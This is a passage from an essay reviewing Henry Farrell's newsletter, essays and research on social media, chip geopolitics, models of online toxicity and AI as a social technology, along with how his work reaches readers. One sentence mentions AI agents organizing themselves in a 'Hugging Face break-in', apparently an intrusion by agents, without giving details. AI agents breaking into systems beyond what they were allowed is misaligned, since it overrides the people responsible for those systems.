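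Farrell's best evidence was a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended seminars on free-market economics. Right-wing foundations paid for the seminars, which were held at pleasant resorts. The seminars measurably changed the judges' decisions over the long term, and also affected colleagues who had not attended.

The panopticon in the title is Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few supervisors can watch everyone. Farrell's modern example was Amazon's Flex delivery service, whose algorithms track drivers, assign routes and drop drivers, usually without a human hearing the driver's side. Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon knew this would lead to mistaken firings but found it cheaper to accept them than to investigate.

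Smith did not notice the post for two years. In his reply, *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, he conceded that he had not thought systematically about surveillance. He also accepted that rich people might use their money to subvert democracy, then use the proceeds to do it again. But he argued that Americans tolerated technology fortunes because they liked the products ("The iPhone was the only argument Steve Jobs really needed"), and he still thought it circular to call all persuasion a form of power.

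Researchers can answer the charge of circularity by measuring money and connections first and then seeing whose ideas spread. The judges, however, are evidence of paid persuasion, which already worried Smith. His point about the iPhone explains why people buy phones, but not why delivery drivers should have to accept being managed by an algorithm. Farrell declined to enter the debate over automation, so he didn't answer Smith's doubts about steering invention. Giving the public more say over technology would achieve little if nobody can tell in advance which inventions will help workers.

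### Distorted publics

Smith's customers know what they like, but they are less likely to know what other citizens think. *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* (Farrell, January 2025) argues that social media do the most harm to this understanding of other citizens. It describes disinformation as a real problem but a smaller one than the damage to democratic publics. A democratic public is the collective body of citizens as votes, polls, media and platforms represent it to them.

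In earlier work with Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg, Farrell argued that people are bad at spotting flaws in their own reasoning but good at spotting flaws in other people's. Democracies can therefore solve problems through stubborn disagreement, provided that people feel some pressure to drop their worst ideas and have a reasonable picture of who disagrees with whom.

Every method of representing the public also changes it. Elections in which the candidate with the most votes takes the seat encourage two large parties. People can learn from polls what their side is supposed to believe. Farrell took from the sociologists Andrew Perrin and Katherine McFarland the example of Republicans who told pollsters that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim. These Republicans did not believe this in the way they believed that water is wet. They gave that answer partly to show which side they were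 on.

Social media work similarly. An algorithm selects some posts and buries others. Users infer from the selection what their allies think and what their opponents want. They then adjust what they say and which causes they join, and other users see the results. People can end up in a very different political fight even if none of them has changed their mind about a fact.

Farrell got the idea from a 2019 magazine article about internet pornography. Few viewers pay, so the sites cater to those who do, some of whom have unusual tastes. Other viewers, including teenagers, come to think these tastes are normal, and some act on them. Farrell argued that everything on X is similarly shaped by the tastes of its owner, Elon Musk. In December 2024, Musk helped to kill a congressional spending bill and announced that the voice of the people had triumphed. In *Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors*, Farrell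 replied that the voice was Musk's own, amplified by his platform. He compared X to a Philip K. Dick novel in which one predatory teenager's mind keeps taking over everyone else's world. In a 2026 *Financial Times* essay, *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, Farrell and Dan Wang used Dick's work to describe the future that technology is bringing.

Shalizi agreed with the diagnosis but thought the owners were not the main problem. In *The Distortion Is Inherent in the Signal*, Shalizi (2025) pointed out that a few people write most of the posts. Suppose ninety members of a forum each post once a week and ten each post five times a day. The ten write 350 of the week's 440 posts, or about 80 percent. Followers are also very unevenly distributed.

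A user's reach is roughly the number of posts multiplied by the number of followers. Suppose the share of users with more than *x* posts falls off as *x*<sup>−α</sup>, and the share with more than *x* followers as *x*<sup>−β</sup>. If the two are independent, reach falls off with the smaller exponent, so it is about as unequal as the more unequal of the two. Shalizi suspected that prolific posters also have more followers, which would make reach even more unequal. People who write a great deal, Shalizi included by his own account, tend to have odd preoccupations, so feeds would misrepresent the public even if nobody interfered. Even a mailing list could have this effect. On this view, taking X away from Musk would remove only one source of distortion.

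The philosopher Dan Williams is more sceptical about blaming platforms, and argues in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that America's trouble agreeing on facts has deeper causes than social media. In a passage reprinted by the history site Bunk, he recalls the tobacco industry's propaganda and McCarthyism, and notes that there is little evidence that conspiracy theorizing has increased. His argument weakens the disinformation theory more than Farrell's, which is about what people think others believe. But newspapers and party machines also gave citizens a skewed picture of one another, so Farrell needs to show that social media skew it more.

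Farrell has not yet tested the argument, which he told readers to treat with scepticism. The pornography and Musk examples only illustrate it. Researchers could test it by asking people for their own opinions and for their guesses about the opinions of allies and opponents, then comparing the guesses with what those groups actually say. If Farrell is right, changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group should change their guesses even when their own opinions stay the same. It should also change what they are willing to say or support in public. If people who avoid social media guess just as badly, social media is probably not the main cause.

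Farrell admits that he doesn't know what a healthy online public would look like. In the interview with Sahay, he described an ideal from the philosopher John Dewey, in which experts understand a problem, the public understands its consequences, and each learns from the other. He thinks no such exchange exists for AI. People are angry about data centres, but no institution connects their anger with what researchers know.

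### Chips and other hubs

In his posts on geopolitics, Farrell asks what governments can do when they control a system that others depend on, the same question he asks about Musk. His research with Newman began with networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which the United States has used to pressure its enemies. Advanced computer chips offer similar control, because a government that can withhold them has some influence over who trains the largest AI models.

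In the Becker review, Farrell reported from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration thought self-improving AI was close, a belief he had written about in 2023. He wrote that this was the main reason they denied China the best chips. They thought that if America stayed ahead for just a couple of years, it might gain a lasting advantage. Near the end of its term, the administration tried to sort countries into three groups with different access to chips and advanced models. The Trump administration preferred deals, and offered chips to Gulf states that promised huge investments.

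Farrell thought the Biden policy was a risky bet, partly because the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that chips might not give America the control it expected. In the interview with Sahay, he described two possible futures for the industry. A few companies might run AI much like a utility, which would give governments another hub to fight over. Or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might spread so widely that no government could easily regulate them.

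## How posts, press essays and research feed one another, and who reads them

Farrell's posts on chips apply a theory he and Newman had already published in an academic journal. His work on AI has more often started in the newsletter and talks and later moved into journals. His magazine essays come between the newsletter and the journals, and the newsletter has expanded, annotated or reprinted them.

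### From print to the newsletter

*The Economist* published the original shoggoth essay on 21 June 2023, and Farrell posted his longer version nine days later. That December he reprinted the essay on AI's religious schism with the magazine's permission. The essay on epic songs appeared on 28 October 2026. Farrell announced it with a summary the next day and published the full text in the newsletter on 16 November.

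The newsletter also supplied references missing from the essay in *The Economist*. *The Economist* discourages links to outside sources, which made it hard to credit Shanahan and his colleagues for the idea of role play, so Farrell credited them in the announcement. When Shalizi and Farrell reprinted the essay, they restored two links that had been lost in editing.

Farrell treats academic papers similarly. In *International relations has a problem with the future*, Farrell (2026) introduced a paper he had written for a series on the second Trump administration. The series comes from a forum named after the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose book *System Effects* applied complexity science to world politics. Farrell thinks the book's best ideas are "buried deep" and tried to draw them out.

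The central idea is that feedback can either bring down an existing order or preserve it. Suppose the United States cuts a country off from dollar payments and other governments respond by building a separate payment system. Each new member makes that system more useful to the next, and this positive feedback can bring down the old order. If the new system proves unreliable and its members drift back to the dollar, the feedback is negative and the old order survives. Farrell argues that nobody can tell early on which kind will win. Testing rival predictions against one another is therefore "a hopeless endeavor", because the regularities in past data may be breaking down.

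Farrell wants international relations scholars to produce many incompatible accounts of the future instead, and to check only that none is obviously wrong or self-contradictory. Governments could then look for policies that would work in several of these futures. He expected this to annoy almost everyone in the field. He reduces the grand theories, such as realism (states must compete for power) and liberalism (shared interests lead them to cooperate), to a few notions about feedback, and he tells statistical researchers that their methods are not much help at the moment.

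This is sensible advice about preparing for surprises, but a government cannot prepare for everything. It has to guess which futures are likelier, and the standard of "not obviously wrong" rules out very few. Scholars could make their scenarios more useful by naming an early sign that would count against each one. Farrell's theory of AI should still be tested, because researchers can run an experiment on AI agents in an afternoon, while an international order may take decades to change.

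### An argument about online toxicity

In February 2024, Farrell answered a critic in a post about a short article he had written with Shalizi, before it came out in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. Many people blame the spread of false beliefs in American politics on algorithms that keep users scrolling. In *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, Farrell and Shalizi (2024) asked what would have happened without those algorithms. They imagined an internet that had stayed as it was in about 2012, when people could publish their own material and find other people's through simple search engines. They assumed that people mostly look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe.

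In their model, one dissatisfied person goes looking for such reasons each day. With probability *ρ*, the person joins an existing group, and larger groups attract proportionally more newcomers because search engines favor what others have already linked to. Otherwise the person starts a new group. Let *N<sub>k</sub>* be the number of groups with *k* members after *t* people have searched. It rises when a group of *k* − 1 gains a member and falls when a group of *k* does. For groups of two or more, each new searcher therefore changes it on average by

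*ρ*[(*k* − 1)*N*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *kN<sub>k</sub>*] / *t*.

If the proportions settle down, so that *N<sub>k</sub>* = *p<sub>k</sub>t*, then

*p<sub>k</sub>* = *p*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1/*ρ*).

For large groups, *p<sub>k</sub>* falls off slowly, roughly as *k*<sup>−(1 + 1/*ρ*)</sup>, and more slowly still as *ρ* rises. In Farrell and Shalizi's illustration, where *ρ* is 2/3, 60 percent of groups have a single member, while groups of a hundred or more contain about 13 percent of all the people. If better search engines raise *ρ* to 0.9, those large groups contain more than 60 percent of the people.

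Before the web, people could usually find only the groups near them. Farrell and Shalizi modeled this by splitting a million people into a thousand separate populations of a thousand, and the very large groups could no longer form. They concluded that something like today's mess would exist without modern feeds, although feeds may make it worse. They looked to Wikipedia for a remedy, because its rules require people who disagree to argue under shared standards of evidence. They cited a study that found Wikipedia articles were better, on average, when the editors had sharp political differences.

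In *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* at Crooked Timber, Farrell (2024) set out several objections from his friend Nate Matias, who favors research done with affected communities. Matias thought "toxicity" had no agreed meaning and could be a way to avoid harder debates. He read the model as assuming that many small groups are worse than a few large ones. He also wanted more evidence and, like the communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, worried that talk of polarization distracts people from racism, sexism and inequality.

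Farrell accepted that the word was imprecise. He replied that Matias had the argument about group size backwards. In Farrell's view, small groups with odd beliefs pull in different directions and partly cancel each other out, whereas the web lets a mistaken belief gather a huge following. He largely agreed with Matias about inequality, and accepted that America's old consensus had depended on silencing Black people and others. But he thought democracy still needs most people to believe that votes are counted fairly and that losers will leave office.

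Farrell defended the thought experiment by comparing it with the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's models, in which one group can come to treat another unfairly even when nobody is prejudiced. The models show that getting rid of prejudice might not be enough to prevent unfair treatment, not that prejudice is harmless. He conceded that his own framework was "severely empirically limited".

The comparison is fair, but the equations describe only the sizes of groups and would apply equally well to groups of birdwatchers. False beliefs come into the model only through its assumption about what people are looking for. The model therefore supports the claim that large groups with false beliefs can form without feeds, but it doesn't show how much feeds contribute. The published article kept "toxicity" in its title but explained that the word mainly meant "distorted or false beliefs". It also thanked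 Matias for comments.

### How the AI argument reached the journals

The argument about AI took longer to reach a journal. Shalizi's 2010 blog post and the 2023 shoggoth essay came first. Farrell developed the idea over the following winter in newsletter posts such as *ChatGPT is an engine of cultural transmission* and *The political economy of Blurry JPEGs*. In April 2024, he told Crooked Timber's readers that he would soon be "riffing on" Gopnik's idea of cultural technologies at Harvard's Carr Center. He later recommended the talk in his newsletter as a half-hour summary of the newsletter's main themes.

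The economist Brad DeLong posted the video with a summary by ChatGPT, which repeated the automatic transcript's error of "shagas" for "shoggoth". According to the summary in DeLong's *HenryFarrellBot*, Farrell combined Gopnik's idea with Shalizi's early Singularity and the comparison with markets and bureaucracies. He also used the anthropologist Scott Atran's work to explain why people see intentions in a chatbot. Even allowing for ChatGPT's mistakes, most of the *Science* article's argument was in place about ten months before it appeared in March 2025. The newsletter was one source for the article, but Gopnik had been developing her part of the argument independently.

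The later argument about epics also began informally, in two posts from 2025. Shalizi wrote one about card catalogs, which Farrell reprinted, and Farrell wrote the other about *The Singer of Tales*.

*AI as Social Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on what summaries leave out, came out on 11 May 2026, between those posts and the *Economist* essay. The newsletter has a post with nearly the same title, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, but it isn't clear which came first.

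### A research agenda, and who pays for it

Farrell was also writing his own article for political scientists, "AI as Governance." In January 2025, two months before the *Science* article, he listed it as forthcoming in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, and it came out later that year. He begins by complaining that political scientists have had "remarkably little to say" about AI, perhaps because the technology is complicated and the public debate puts them off.

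Farrell proposes two ways to study AI. Researchers can treat it as a tool of existing systems and ask how sorting information on a huge scale changes markets, bureaucracies and democracies, as when a welfare office uses an LLM to summarize case files. They can also treat it as a new system of governance, with its own way of representing people and coordinating what they do. For example, if millions of people ask the same few models how to bargain with a landlord, the models' answers may begin to set the terms of tenancies without anyone passing a rule.

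Several of the questions come from the shoggoth post, where Farrell asked whether LLMs could capture knowledge that prices miss, and whether officials might replace fixed categories with summaries written for each case. Someone who loses a benefit can usually follow the records behind an ordinary decision, but would find it much harder to trace how a model had used the file. He also wondered what would happen if pollsters questioned simulated citizens instead of real ones. These are practical research topics. Political scientists could, for example, compare how often people win appeals against decisions made with and without a model. The agenda now also needs to cover how groups of AI agents organize themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

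On 6 September 2026, Farrell, Gopnik and Evans published *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* in *The New York Times*. They argued that social science grew out of the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, when people wanted reliable information about how others were living. The journalist Henry Mayhew, for instance, calculated that hundreds of Londoners lived by collecting bones, rags and cigar ends from the street. They think AI calls for a similar effort, but the Trump administration has sharply cut federal funding for social science just as OpenAI and Anthropic are offering large sums for work on the transition to an AI economy. Many researchers have left universities for AI companies. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans accept that some people in the companies care about the public interest, but think the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than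 questioning it".

Six days later, Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, went further than his co-authors had agreed to. He suspects that the companies are paying partly to make the unpopular build-out of AI more acceptable. He also asked what a well-funded social science should do, a question the newspaper essay had mostly left out. That essay had relied on the sociologist Charles Tilly's history of the field. Tilly had also complained that social scientists were stuck with nineteenth-century worries, and wanted them to study large historical processes more ambitiously. Farrell thinks this is the right approach to AI, which he regards as the latest shock in a long industrial revolution.

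The follow-up opens with a quarrel over the Navier-Stokes problem. An outside mathematician had been working on an approach that OpenAI then overtook with millions of dollars' worth of computing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI offered help and credit, and says he meant the offer as collaboration. When the mathematician threatened to go public, Bubeck reportedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Farrell compared this to the offer nobody can refuse in *The Godfather*.

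The quarrel shows how unequal a company and a scholar can be, but it concerned credit for a proof and offers little evidence about whether funding changes what social scientists find. The study of judges at sponsored seminars, which Farrell used against Noah Smith, is more relevant. A direct test would compare studies of AI and jobs by source of funding, including which questions the researchers never asked. Researchers who stay independent may also lack the best records of how people use the models, because the companies hold them.

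### Readers

Neither Farrell nor Substack is known to have published a subscriber count. The directory Sidestack lists more than 4,000 free subscribers but gives no date for the figure. Another directory, Reletter, counts 129 issues and ranks the newsletter 143rd in a Substack chart. Its entry describes Farrell's 2025 post on epic songs as two months old, so the issue count dates from early 2026 at the latest.

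The same entry suggests that many readers come for international politics. A post about America treating Western Europe as an enemy had 271 likes, while the post on epic songs, which was about the same age, had 60. The gap was smaller in November 2026, when the reprinted *Economist* essay had 83 likes and 15 comments and *The foreign policy "Blob" exists* (Farrell, 2026) had 97 likes and 46 comments. In that post, Farrell answered the political scientist Dan Drezner, who had argued in his own newsletter the same morning that Washington no longer has a foreign policy consensus worth the name. Farrell had hoped in 2023 that this kind of argument between bloggers would return.

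Most of the identifiable readers write about politics or technology themselves. DeLong sent the shoggoth post to his own subscribers, with a note on how LLMs might fit in with markets and bureaucracies, and listed eleven of Farrell's posts under the Harvard talk. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on giving the public more say over technology, recommends the newsletter on its Substack page. So does Samuel Chambers, a political theorist who is also at Johns Hopkins. When Sahay and his co-host Kate Mackenzie introduced their podcast interview with Farrell in November 2026, they linked to a newsletter post to explain what he means by a social technology. These readers are easy to find because they publicly share what they read, so they may not be typical of the newsletter's several thousand subscribers.

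Other invitations are better evidence of interest in Farrell's books and papers than in the newsletter. Ezra Klein interviewed him about weaponized interdependence in February 2026. In October, Farrell was due to speak at the Conference on Language Modeling in San Francisco, a meeting for people who build and study LLMs, and the next day at Berkeley on a research agenda for political science. Gopnik and Evans were also on the conference programme, so that invitation may have owed more to the *Science* article than to the newsletter.

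The vocabulary is even harder to trace. In September 2026, the mathematician Nestor Guillen described the agents that solved Navier-Stokes as wrappers around an older "cultural technology", the accumulated knowledge of mathematics. Farrell and Shalizi quoted him approvingly in *The Economist*. But the term is Gopnik's, and Guillen could have picked it up from her, from *Science* or from the newsletter.
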